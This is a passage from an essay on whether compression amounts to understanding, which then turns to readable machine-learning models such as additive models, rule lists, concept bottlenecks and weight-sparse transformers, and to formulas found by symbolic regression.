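The slogan "comprehension is compression" comes from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, one of the founders of the theory behind MDL. In *Epistemology as Information Theory*, he treats a scientific theory as a computer program that calculates the facts. Any finite set of facts has a program of the same length that just prints them, so fitting the facts is not enough. A theory succeeds only to the extent that it is smaller than the facts. In *Meta Math! The Quest for Omega*, he applies the same idea to mathematics, where a few axioms compress all the theorems that follow from them. Zenil (2019), in *Compression is Comprehension*, defends the slogan by arguing that a better model explains more with less.

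In 1991, Daniel Dennett proposed a related test for whether a pattern is real. Data contain a pattern if some description of them is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description. By this test the rival astronomer has found something real, since planets do return to the same places at regular intervals. Dennett also allowed that two people might track different patterns in the same data, with different rates of error, without either being mistaken. This seems right about patterns, but it means that a person can find a real pattern without knowing what produced it.

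A second argument for identity starts from prediction. Marcus Hutter holds that compressing optimally and predicting optimally are the same task. The argument relies on an ideal predictor that Ray Solomonoff described in 1964, which averages the predictions of every possible program and gives a program q of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. If S(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the ideal predictor and the program q give to data x, then

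−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + n

In other words, the ideal predictor never needs more than n extra bits to encode the data, however much data there is. If some short program predicts the world well, the ideal predictor will soon do about as well. No computer can carry out the full calculation, but the result has encouraged people to use compression as a test of intelligence. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces this idea from Mahoney's text-compression tests of 1999 to Hutter's 2006 prize for compressing Wikipedia.

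Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, showed how to convert real predictors into compressors. To encode their example, the word AIXI, the encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. The model gives the letter A a probability of 0.45, so an A narrows the interval to 0 to 0.45. It then gives I a probability of 0.6, so an I narrows the interval to 60 per cent of that width, from 0.09 to 0.36. By the end of the word, any number inside the interval identifies the whole word. Likely letters narrow the interval only slightly, and a wide interval takes few bits to specify. The number of bits is almost exactly −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the text, which is also the quantity that engineers minimise when they train a language model.

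A compressor can also be converted into a predictor. With gzip, a common program for shrinking files, the fewer bits a possible next character would add to the compressed file, the more probable it is. Delétang and colleagues used gzip this way to complete the right half of photographs. The results were much noisier than those of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, though neither produced a coherent picture.

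Chinchilla compressed the first billion bytes of the English Wikipedia to 8.3 per cent of their original size, compared with 32.3 per cent for gzip. Although it was trained mainly on text, it also compressed small patches of photographs better than PNG, a format designed for images. But these figures omit L(M), and with the parameters included, the compressed Wikipedia file is 140 times as large as the original. A network with only 3.2 million parameters, trained on a tenth of the same file, compressed the whole file to 17.7 per cent with its parameters included. On images, however, its output was more than twice the size of the input. The two-part measure therefore ranks the small network far above Chinchilla on the Wikipedia file, even though Chinchilla compresses unfamiliar material far better.

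Someone who equates compression with understanding can reply that Chinchilla learnt from far more than a gigabyte of text, and that over terabytes it might save more space than its parameters take up. One can also train a model on the data while encoding them, and then count the length of the training program instead of the parameters. Both replies are fair, but they mean that a model's amount of compression depends on which data we include and how we count the model itself.

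In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, applied the argument from prediction to language models. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, report that he called text a "projection of the world" and argued that a model which predicts text well enough must have worked out what lies behind it. To predict the name of the culprit at the end of a detective story, for example, it has to follow the clues and the lies. This argument is persuasive for a perfect predictor, but an actual predictor's score depends mostly on other things. Suppose a novel has 100,000 words, a model needs 4 bits for each, and there are eight suspects. Solving the crime shortens the encoding by 3 bits out of 400,000. Such reductions add up over millions of stories, and training does reward them, but a model could compress fiction very well and still be poor at solving crimes.

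### Compression and meaning in language models

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models that organise words compactly also preserve what the words mean to people. The researchers used three psychological studies from the 1970s, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, in which people had judged how well items fit a category. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin. The researchers extracted embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model, from more than 40 models, including the language models BERT and Llama. For each model, they then used the k-means algorithm to sort the items into as many groups as the people had used.

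The groups matched the human categories fairly well. The models scored about 0.55 at their best layers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, at least as high as models a hundred times its size. The researchers also measured how close each item's embedding was to that of its category name, and compared this with how typical people thought the item was. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models and only 0.38 for BERT. So the embeddings grouped robins with penguins but mostly didn't reflect that people see robins as more typical birds.

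Shani and colleagues then gave each way of grouping the items a score,

score = complexity + distortion

and treated a lower score as better compression. Complexity is the number of bits that an item's group tells us about which item it is. If 32 words fall into four groups of eight, learning a word's group cuts the possibilities from 32 to 8, which is 2 bits. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its group. The models' groups always had lower scores than the human categories, and the researchers concluded that the models compress aggressively while people keep "inefficient" categories that are more useful for reasoning.

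This comparison shows less than it seems to, because the k-means algorithm searches for groups with small squared distances to their centres, which is what the distortion term rewards. People formed their categories without reference to distances inside a model, so those categories were likely to score worse whatever the models had learnt. The typicality result doesn't have this flaw, but it concerns distances between embeddings, and a model might still answer correctly if asked which bird is more typical.

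The researchers also found no clear relation between the models' scores and their results on MMLU, a test covering many subjects (correlation −0.20). This finding is compatible with *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), whose title claims a direct relation between compression and ability, because that paper measures how few bits a model needs to encode text, while Shani and colleagues measure how tidily a thousand words cluster inside a model. Either measure could be related to understanding even if the other is not.

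### A kernel that generates the rest

In *Understanding as Compression*, the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld applies a version of the identity claim to people and takes account of what they can do. He observes that just before an exam his logic students may be able to recite more than he can. They have memorised a proof of twenty or thirty steps, and he hasn't, because he can work it out from a few rules and strategies. A fellow graduate student of his once memorised an entire proof to save time in an exam, and would have been lost if he had forgotten one step in the middle.

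On this account, the student lacked a representational kernel, a small store of information from which a person can generate the rest. One person understands something better than another if she can generate more useful information about it from a kernel that is smaller and accurate. What counts as useful depends on the occasion. Someone who knows a few principles of supply and demand can work out how a hurricane in the Gulf of Mexico will affect the price of oil without having stored anything about hurricanes. Someone who only knows which button starts a forecasting program doesn't understand much, because the program generates the information.

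Wilkenfeld grants that his central idea is the same as in Friedman's and Kitcher's accounts of unification, but his account concerns what a person can represent and use, so he does not have to treat all understanding as a set of arguments. He can also address very simple cases. When he tells his six-year-old daughter that he is late because a meeting ran long, she has one causal fact and nothing further to derive from it. He says that she may understand a little and that his wife, who has sat through such meetings, understands more. That seems right, but then the daughter's understanding comes from knowing a cause, not from compression.

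Whether the epicycles count as understanding depends on the word "accurate" in Wilkenfeld's definition. If the kernel has to be accurate, the thirty circles fail because they are false, however short they are. Wilkenfeld is willing to drop the requirement if philosophers like Elgin are right that falsehoods can give understanding, and the rival astronomer would then understand the planet nearly as well as the one with the ellipse. He accepts a similar result in a footnote about 22 noisy points that come from a quadratic curve, where he says that a tenth-degree polynomial gives more understanding of "these data and no other". The quadratic does better only when we also want to understand the data's place in the wider world. Morales Carbonell, in *Compressing Graphs*, notes that adding falsehoods can make a body of information more compressible, just as adding truths can.

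Wilkenfeld also denies that understanding an event requires knowledge of its causes. He once forgot who Archduke Ferdinand was, but he remembered that the assassination had started the First World War, and from this he inferred correctly that the victim was important and the killers foreign. He used his kernel to reason from an effect to true information. We can find the height of a flagpole from its shadow in the same way, though the shadow doesn't explain the height. Wilkenfeld answers that a why-question may be a request for causes, and then only causal information can answer it. This is reasonable, but he thereby concedes the point that matters for fitted formulas, which is that a compact kernel may give someone a good command of a subject without her knowing why anything in it happens.

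### Compression as a by-product

Queloz and Beckmann agree that understanding and compression go together but deny that they are identical. They hold that understanding a domain means having a mental model of its relational structure, an internal representation whose parts are related as the parts of the domain are. Such a model makes the domain less surprising, and a person need not store separately what she can predict. Compression is therefore a by-product of understanding, which they call its "representational shadow". David Freeborn similarly holds that compression in neural networks is necessary but not sufficient for understanding.

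In one thought experiment, a stenographer rewrites Brahe's catalogue in shorthand. The book becomes much shorter, but nobody has learnt anything about the heavens. A zip program can likewise shorten a text without understanding what it is about. Queloz and Beckmann reply that even these compressions depend on some structure. The stenographer exploits regularities in Brahe's notation, and the zip program exploits repeated strings and common symbols, which is why gzip can serve as a crude predictor. They call compression "promiscuous" because quite different structures can be used to shorten the same data. We should therefore ask which structure a compression captures.

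This deals with the stenographer, whose shorthand, unlike Kepler's laws, doesn't help us predict where Mars will be in ten years. The epicycles are harder to dismiss, because they capture a regularity in the planet's own motion and forecast its position as well as the ellipse does. Queloz and Beckmann can appeal to scope. They grade depth of understanding by how compressed and accurate a model is and how wide a range of data it covers, and the epicycles do badly on moons and comets. But an astronomer with data on only one planet would have little evidence that the epicycles were wrong.

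Wider scope doesn't always help either. Suppose a rule gives a 95 per cent chance of a storm whenever a barometer's reading drops sharply. When the storm comes, recording it takes 0.07 bits. The rule will look just as good if we add records from a thousand cities. Now suppose someone pushes the needle down by hand on 100 calm days. Under the rule, recording each day without a storm takes 4.3 bits, or 430 in all, whereas always giving storms an even chance would take only 100. Description length can therefore reveal a causal mistake, but only when the data include the results of interventions. Queloz and Beckmann require a mental model to support reasoning about what would happen if things were different. That requirement is right, but it comes from their definition of understanding, not from L(M) + L(D|M).

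The same difficulty affects their map of four kinds of understanding, which plots a model's simplicity against its predictive power.

| | Weak prediction | Strong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model | Schematic: a historian's general picture of how wars begin | Elegant: Newton's laws |
| Complex model | Nascent: Brahe's observations | Opaque: large neural networks and climate models |

The map is useful for describing how Brahe's tables gave way to Kepler's laws and then to Newton's. It also has a place for historians, who can say something about what might have happened if the Archduke had lived but can't predict much. But neither axis measures whether the parts of a model correspond to anything real. The map places thirty epicycles close to Kepler's ellipse because they are short compared with a list of 10,000 positions and they predict well.

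### One connective instead of five

In 1993 Paul Humphreys raised a different problem, which is that a more compact system can be harder to reason with. Logicians usually work with five connectives: "and", "or", "not", "if … then" and "if and only if". In 1913 Henry Sheffer showed that one is enough. With this connective, now called the Sheffer stroke, A ↑ B means that A and B are not both true. "Not A" becomes A ↑ A, and "A or B" becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B). Jean Nicod then reduced the axioms of propositional logic to a single formula written with the stroke. Most people find the resulting system much harder to reason with than the usual one.

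Wilkenfeld answers that most of us simply memorise the stroke system, so no compression takes place in our heads. Queloz and Beckmann answer that the system shortens the list of connectives, which lowers L(M), but lengthens everyday statements, which raises L(D|M) and outweighs the saving. "A if and only if B" takes three symbols in the usual notation and 23 with the stroke, not counting brackets. They add that the reduction does give understanding to someone who wants to know about logic itself, because it shows that the other connectives are dispensable.

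The point about logic itself is convincing, but the bit count doesn't settle the rest. Anyone who uses the stroke can define the other connectives once, in a few dozen symbols, and then use them as abbreviations. This returns long statements to their usual length, so over a large body of reasoning the two systems need almost the same number of symbols. Deriving anything from Nicod's axiom is still very hard because of the work of unpacking. Description length doesn't measure that work, since it counts the symbols in a program and not the steps it takes to run. Queloz and Beckmann list ease of manipulation among the pressures that favour a short model, but here the shorter set of axioms is harder to manipulate. De Regt's test, whether a person can see what follows without a detailed calculation, captures the problem more directly.

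The opposite objection is that some people understand things that no one can compress into principles. A wise judge or a chess grandmaster may be unable to say how she reaches her decisions. Queloz and Beckmann reply that she must still have a compressed model, because she handles new cases that she can't have memorized. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the description length of a grandmaster's judgement. If success in new cases is enough to prove compression, the claim that understanding always comes with compression is hard to test.

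### Teaching and trust

Human theories tend to be much simpler than accurate prediction requires. Limited memory explains part of this, and so does the danger of overfitting. Queloz and Beckmann think social life explains much of the rest. We can seldom watch a doctor for long enough to learn how she handles unusual cases, so we ask her to explain her diagnosis and trust her if she can quickly state the principles behind it. Teaching has a similar effect, because a teacher can pass on a few principles in an afternoon but can't pass on years of experience. On their account, understanding becomes simple because people have to display it and teach it to others. A neural network trained only for accuracy is under no such pressure, so we should expect it to be opaque.

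The account fits the examples, but the evidence for it is thin. Someone who worked alone and never taught anybody would also want theories that she could remember and that didn't overfit, and Queloz and Beckmann offer no case that separates her motives from the social ones. An experiment might separate them by having two groups learn to predict the same system and telling only one group that it would have to teach what it learned. We could then see whether that group settled on simpler but less accurate rules.

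If the account is right, it is also a reason to be cautious about readable models. Queloz and Beckmann treat concise explanation as a good, though fallible, sign of understanding, because people find it hard to explain a subject consistently without a model of it. A fitted formula weakens that connection, since a computer can find the formula and a person can then explain it fluently. A teacher who relies on the formula that includes only tuition can state it to parents in one sentence, answer questions about it and teach it to a colleague, but nothing in her explanation would reveal that the formula overstates the effect of extra tuition.

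## What do models built to be readable show their readers?

The tuition formula has a single coefficient, so a teacher can understand it at a glance. Models for medical and legal decisions usually need dozens of inputs. Statisticians and computer scientists have devised several kinds of model that people can still read at that size, though readers learn something different from each.

### Curves, rules and named concepts

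A generalized additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the heights of the curves:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here x₁ to xₚ are the inputs, each f is a curve that shows how one input changes the prediction, and β₀ is a baseline. E[y] is the expected outcome, and the function g converts it to a scale on which effects add up. For a yes-or-no outcome, E[y] is the probability p of a yes, and g usually converts it to the log odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Gelman and Hill's test-score formula is a special case in which each input has a constant slope and g leaves the score unchanged.

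Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, fitted an additive model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11 per cent of whom died. The baseline is −2.2 on the log-odds scale, which corresponds to a 10 per cent chance of death. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1. If a patient has both and her other measurements add nothing, her total is about −0.85, or a 30 per cent chance of death. A doctor can check this sum and see how much of it comes from the fever.

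A pure sum of curves can't represent a case where the effect of one input depends on another. Caruana and colleagues looked for pairs of inputs that would reduce the errors left by the single curves, and added 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. Each pair appears as a coloured map. The map for age and cancer shows that cancer adds most to the risk of the youngest patients. The whole model can be shown in 56 plots, one for each of the 46 inputs and one for each of the 10 pairs.

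A rule list is a series of if-then statements, and the first one that applies gives the answer. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, printed a well-known example in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). It predicts whether the police will arrest a defendant again within two years:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
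3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

A reader can see that a 22-year-old with one prior offence gets a "no" and that a second offence would change it to a "yes". A decision tree works similarly, except that the questions branch. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, report Tim Räz's point that a linear model is readable because it combines its inputs in a simple way, while a tree is readable because it divides the possible cases into simple regions.

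Neither form works well when the inputs are the pixels of a photograph, because a curve for one pixel would mean nothing to anybody. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues proposed a way round this in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). A neural network first maps the image to a list of concepts that people have named, and a second model computes the answer from those concepts alone:

image → concepts → answer

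In one example, the concepts are 112 attributes of birds, such as wing colour and beak shape, and the answer is one of 200 species. In another, the network detects signs of arthritis in an X-ray of a knee, and the second model grades the severity. If a radiologist sees that the network has missed a bone spur, she can correct that entry and the second model will recompute the grade. She can read the second model if it is simple enough, but the network is still an ordinary opaque one, so she can see only the list of concepts it outputs.

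### Why build them this way?

Rudin thinks that people who make high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of opaque ones with post-hoc explanations. An explanation can't match an opaque model in every case, because then we could use the explanation in place of the model. If it matches in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong about the model in the other 10 per cent, and the user doesn't know which cases those are. A readable model avoids this problem because users can read the model itself.

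This argument would be weaker if readable models predicted much worse than opaque ones. Rudin argues that they generally don't, at least for tables of data with meaningful columns. Her rule list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score used by American courts that can draw on more than 130 facts about a defendant. The pneumonia data also support her. The additive model with pairs had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.846 for random forests, an opaque method that averages many trees, and 0.843 for logistic regression, the version of the additive model in which every curve is a straight line. AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is here the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor.

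The case is weaker for images. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) distinguishes strong interpretability by design, which restricts a model to a simple form, from a moderate version that combines a deep network with readable components. He doubts the strong version is feasible in much of medicine and defends the moderate one. His main example is a network for mammograms that imitates how radiologists compare a new image with earlier cases.

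Other philosophers think reliability is enough. Doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands, as long as trials show they work. Grote replies that a drug's measured effect carries over to new hospitals more dependably than a model's accuracy does. For instance, several networks that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays relied on text printed on the image or the position of the patient's shoulders, which can vary between hospitals. A readable model might have revealed this reliance, but so might a test at another hospital. Grote accepts that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work well in new places.

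The word "readable" also covers several things that can come apart. Zachary Lipton separated three kinds of transparency in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018):

- **Simulatability:** a person can take the inputs and work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time.
- **Decomposability:** every input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning of its own.
- **Algorithmic transparency:** we understand the procedure that fits the model, for example well enough to prove that it will find the best solution.

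Rudin's rule list is simulatable, and so is the pneumonia model, given a calculator and enough time. But Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model with 4,456 terms, which predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Each term has a meaning, so the model is decomposable, but nobody could hold all of it in mind. The researchers therefore sorted the terms for each patient and showed the largest. For one patient with a 93 per cent predicted chance of returning, the top four were all counts of earlier hospital stays. A doctor who reads these learns a good deal about this prediction but very little about the model's other terms. Lipton concluded more generally that a compact neural network may be more transparent than a huge linear model or a very deep tree.

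He also warned that the meaning of a part can depend on which other variables the model includes. The apparent effect of flu vaccination on the risk of flu can change direction when a modeller adds old age and weak immunity, just as the coefficient for finishing high school halved when Gelman and Hill added the mother's IQ. A reader could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about flu from a model that has all three kinds of transparency.

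### The asthma curve

The pneumonia data come from a mid-1990s project to predict patients' risk of death, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. But on one of the datasets, a system that learned readable rules produced the rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

The pattern was real. According to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. But the model was meant for deciding who needed a hospital bed. If hospitals had used it to send patients with asthma home as "low risk", those patients would have lost the intensive care that had been protecting them.

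The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to fix it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they couldn't tell what else might need fixing. If pregnant women had also received unusually intensive care, for example, a network might recommend sending them home too. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, although it was less accurate.

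Two decades later, the additive model learned the same pattern, and its plot for asthma showed a lower risk. The readable form was useful here because the plot gave the direction and size of the effect, and a modeller could set it to zero or redraw it without changing the other curves. The other plots revealed more suspicious patterns. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because these patients were treated early and intensively. The curve for heart rate had an odd shape, which led the researchers to discover that the data contained no recorded rates between 40 and 120. Whoever compiled the records had apparently considered those rates normal and entered them as 0.

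The plot could not show why the asthma effect was there. None of the 46 inputs records a patient's treatment, so the fact about intensive care had to come from someone who knew how the hospitals worked, such as a clinician. Suppose that 20 per cent of patients with asthma would die if sent home and 6 per cent would die if treated in intensive care, and that the hospitals sent all of them to intensive care. The records would show a death rate of 6 per cent. They would show the same rate if asthma protected people and 6 per cent would die wherever they were treated. The fitted curve would be identical, but sending these patients home would more than triple their deaths in the first case and make no difference in the second.

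The plot also could not show the correct value. Setting the asthma effect to zero treats these patients as average, but Caruana and colleagues say their risk is much higher than average without hospital care. Estimating how much higher would require records of similar patients who did not receive that care. Refitting the model without the asthma column might not help either, because the curves for related inputs, such as wheezing, could shift to capture part of the same effect. The researchers caution against interpreting the curves as causal.

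The asthma effect also attracted attention because it contradicted what doctors already believed. A distorted curve that matched their expectations would be much harder to notice. For example, the model shows that cancer raises the risk of death, as everyone would expect. If hospitals also treated cancer patients more intensively, the curve would understate the danger of sending them home, but the plot would still look normal.

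Caruana (2022) later pointed out in a lecture that the unedited model is right for a health insurer, which wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care. Asthma patients do die less often under that care. The curve therefore needs repair for one purpose but not the other, and a reader can't tell which from its shape.

### Concepts that carry more than their names

Each plot in the pneumonia model at least has an accurate label, since the input called "age" is the patient's age. In a concept bottleneck, a network computes the inputs to the final step. These inputs may contain information beyond what their names describe, which researchers call concept leakage.

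Suppose two species of bird both have red wings and differ only in their beaks, but the list of concepts leaves out beaks. The network first gives each concept a probability, then uses those probabilities to predict the species. Because its makers train both steps together to get the species right, the network can give "red wings" a probability of 0.93 for one species and 0.97 for the other, and the second step can separate them at 0.95. The second step is then using the beak, through a small difference in probability, but a reader who sees "red wings" in both cases concludes that wing colour decided the species.

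Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). Their model classified handwritten digits as odd or even using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", on images that included neither digit. The correct value of both concepts was always "no", which could not distinguish odd digits from even ones. The model still did well above chance because the probabilities it assigned to the concepts varied with the shape of the digit.

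Leakage also makes correcting a concept by hand less reliable. If a radiologist changes a probability of 0.3 to 1, she also deletes any other information encoded in the 0.3, so the final answer may get worse even though her correction was right.

Modellers can train the first step only on the concept labels, so that training doesn't reward it for passing on other information, and they can round its outputs to yes or no. Both measures reduce accuracy when the list of concepts is too short for the task. In experiments by Koh and colleagues, a bottleneck whose steps were trained separately misidentified about 24 per cent of birds, compared with about 20 per cent for one trained jointly and 17.5 per cent for an ordinary network. Leakage may not explain the whole difference between the two bottlenecks, since joint training can also make the concepts more useful. Still, there is some reason to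 suspect leakage when a bottleneck does unexpectedly well with a short list of concepts.

### A language model with most of its connections removed

Language models have no natural list of inputs to plot, and their neurons typically respond to many unrelated things. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to build a readable language model in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights (the numbers that set the strength of each connection) and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron connected to very few others.

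They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two continuations, such as closing quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they searched for a circuit, the smallest set of parts that could still do the task when they froze every other part at its average activity. The circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well.

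The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and a reader can follow it as easily as a rule list. One neuron is active at an opening quotation mark of either type. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later in the network, an attention head (a component that copies information from earlier text) uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the point where the closing mark belongs.

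A circuit for lists was more revealing. Python closes a list with one square bracket and a list inside another list with two, so the model has to track how deeply the list is nested. The circuit does this by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and checking whether the average exceeds a threshold. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, and found that the complete model failed to close long nested lists. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. Drawing a new conclusion from the displayed structure and confirming it is good evidence that the researchers understood the model's computation. They also knew the data-generating process well enough to see how it differs from that computation. Python's rules match each opening bracket to a closing one however long the list is, while the model relies on an average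 that usually gives the same answer.

Removing more connections from a model of a given size makes its circuits simpler but its predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has simpler circuits and predicts better, but sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues needed about a day of work to interpret each of three circuits by hand, even though they had chosen ones that looked simple. The team doubts that such models will ever match the most capable ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still lists keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as an unsolved problem. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one member of the team calls the need to train a special model a downside, but accepts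 it because the circuits are so clean.

Every weight in a sparse model is open to inspection, but no one reads all of them. People read the circuit that remains after pruning, a separate procedure done after training. The circuit is in effect a post-hoc explanation of a readable model, and it can be wrong in the way Rudin described.

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found that the circuits produced by pruning sometimes don't do what the full model does. Drori trained similar models on children's stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. One task was to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". The pruning data always paired a male name with a female one, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second.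 On sentences with two names of the same gender, the full model was right 81 per cent of the time. Drori ran the pruning from 100 random starts, and many of the resulting circuits got almost all of these sentences wrong, so they can't have been doing what the model does. Pruning also found a circuit with about 30 nodes and over 95 per cent accuracy for a nonsense task, in which the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one.

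As Drori says, these results are stronger evidence against the pruning method than against sparse training. They may also make the problem look worse than it is, because Drori set the pruned parts to zero. Gao and colleagues set them to their average activity, which Drori concedes might be more faithful. The evidence for the nested-list circuit is stronger, because the researchers tested its prediction on the complete model.

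Two teams have since tried other approaches. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited neuron activity rather than constraining the weights. Each layer of their small story-writing model has 8,192 neurons in its main processing block, but only 8 may be active at any point in the text. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons are enough to recover 95 per cent of the probability that the full model gives to "eat". Forcing a neuron associated with hunger to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely.

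Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a dense table of weights W from an existing model as a product of two tables, W ≈ AB, in which most entries are zero, so they don't need to train a special model. This gave smaller circuits than rival methods at the same accuracy, and it worked on one table from a model with 27 billion parameters. It takes much less computation than sparse training, but a person still reads an approximation to the original model.

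### What readers do with what they see

Most arguments for readable models rest on the assumption that people will use what they are shown. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people in all. In the first, 1,250 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model had either two inputs or eight, and participants saw either its coefficients or only its predictions. The predictions were practically the same in every version, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the display.

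When participants first guessed what the model would predict, those who saw a two-input model with its coefficients did best, so they had gained some understanding of it. But they did not follow its predictions more closely when doing so would have helped them, and they were worse at catching its large mistakes. For example, the model priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high because it gave bathrooms a lot of weight. Participants who could see the coefficients corrected this error less than those who could not.

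The researchers suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself. In the last experiment, with 800 people, a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms largely removed the disadvantage, which fits this explanation. The experiments give reason to doubt that a doctor who sees the curves at the bedside will automatically notice when the model is wrong about her patient. They don't show that the pneumonia researchers were wasting their time, because those researchers knew a lot about medicine and inspected a whole model before anyone used it, while most of the participants were not experts and judged one apartment after another.

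Other experiments from those years suggest that even understanding the model itself is harder than its form implies. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out the outputs of small decision trees, logistic regressions and neural networks by hand. People made more mistakes as the number of arithmetic steps grew, so simulatability declines gradually with size. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) studied how data scientists used plots from additive models and from a popular post-hoc method, observing 11 and surveying another 197. Many trusted the plots too much, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed.

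The 2026 papers on sparse language models use another language model as the reader, since no person could check thousands of neurons. Korznikov and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe what passages that strongly activate a neuron have in common, then use only that description to sort 20 new passages by whether they activate the neuron. It was right 87 per cent of the time for their sparse model and 61 per cent for a dense model that predicts text equally well, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The descriptions clearly contain information about the sparse neurons. The score doesn't measure whether a person who read them could predict what the whole model would do, which is a harder question.

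Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set a stricter test for single weights, using one of the OpenAI team's models among others. They remove a weight, find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most, and have a language model write a short rule for where the weight matters. Then they restore the weight only where the rule applies. If removing the weight raises the model's prediction error by 0.010, and restoring it where the rule applies reduces that increase to 0.002, the rule has recovered 80 per cent of the effect. A rule passes if it recovers at least 75 per cent, restoring the weight everywhere else recovers no more than 25 per cent, and the rule applies to no more than half of the text.

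In the OpenAI team's model, 37 per cent of the nonzero weights passed on the text from which the rules were written, but only 15 per cent passed reliably across ten fresh samples. For Pythia-70m, a small dense model, the figures were 12 per cent and 0.4 per cent. Sparse training made many more weights describable, but most weights still had no reliable short description. The weights that passed tended to be important, and about a quarter of the weights with large effects passed. Even for these, the rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the prediction.

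## Is an equation recovered from data a law or a fit?

Even the clearest circuits in a sparse language model cover only a small part of what the model does. In physics and engineering, however, a computer search can sometimes find a whole model that fits in one or two lines of algebra, in the notation scientists use for laws of nature. If reading a model's computation is ever enough to understand the world, it should be enough in these cases.

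### Searching for a formula

Ordinary regression finds the best numbers for a form that the modeller has chosen, while symbolic regression searches for the form as well. The user supplies data and some ingredients, for example the input variables, constants and the four operations of arithmetic. Most programs then imitate evolution:

1. The program builds a large number of random expressions from the ingredients.
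2. It scores each one for accuracy and for length.
3. It keeps the best, changes a symbol in some of them and swaps pieces between others.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 many times, then lists the most accurate expression it has found at each length.

The user still has to choose from the list. PySR, a popular program, helps by dividing each gain in accuracy by the added complexity. Suppose a formula with 9 symbols has an error of 0.50, one with 13 has an error of 0.02, and one with 17 has an error of 0.019. Going from 9 to 13 gains 0.12 per symbol and going from 13 to 17 gains almost nothing, so PySR favours the formula with 13. This is a rough way to keep the description length short.

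*Celestial Machine Learning* (2023) applied a similar program, AI Feynman, to the orbit of Mars. One of the formulas it returned was, after rounding,

r = (0.0274 sin λ + 0.0555 cos λ + 0.6639)^(−1.0007)

where r is the planet's distance from the sun and λ is its angle around the sun. If the exponent were exactly −1, this would be one of Kepler's ellipses, and its eccentricity would be 0.093, which is right for Mars. With −1.0007 the curve is not quite an ellipse. A physicist rounds the exponent to −1 without hesitation and leaves the 0.0555 alone, because she knows about ellipses and knows that planets differ in eccentricity. Someone without that knowledge would see four fitted numbers and have no reason to treat one of them differently.

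### Recovering the Lorenz equations

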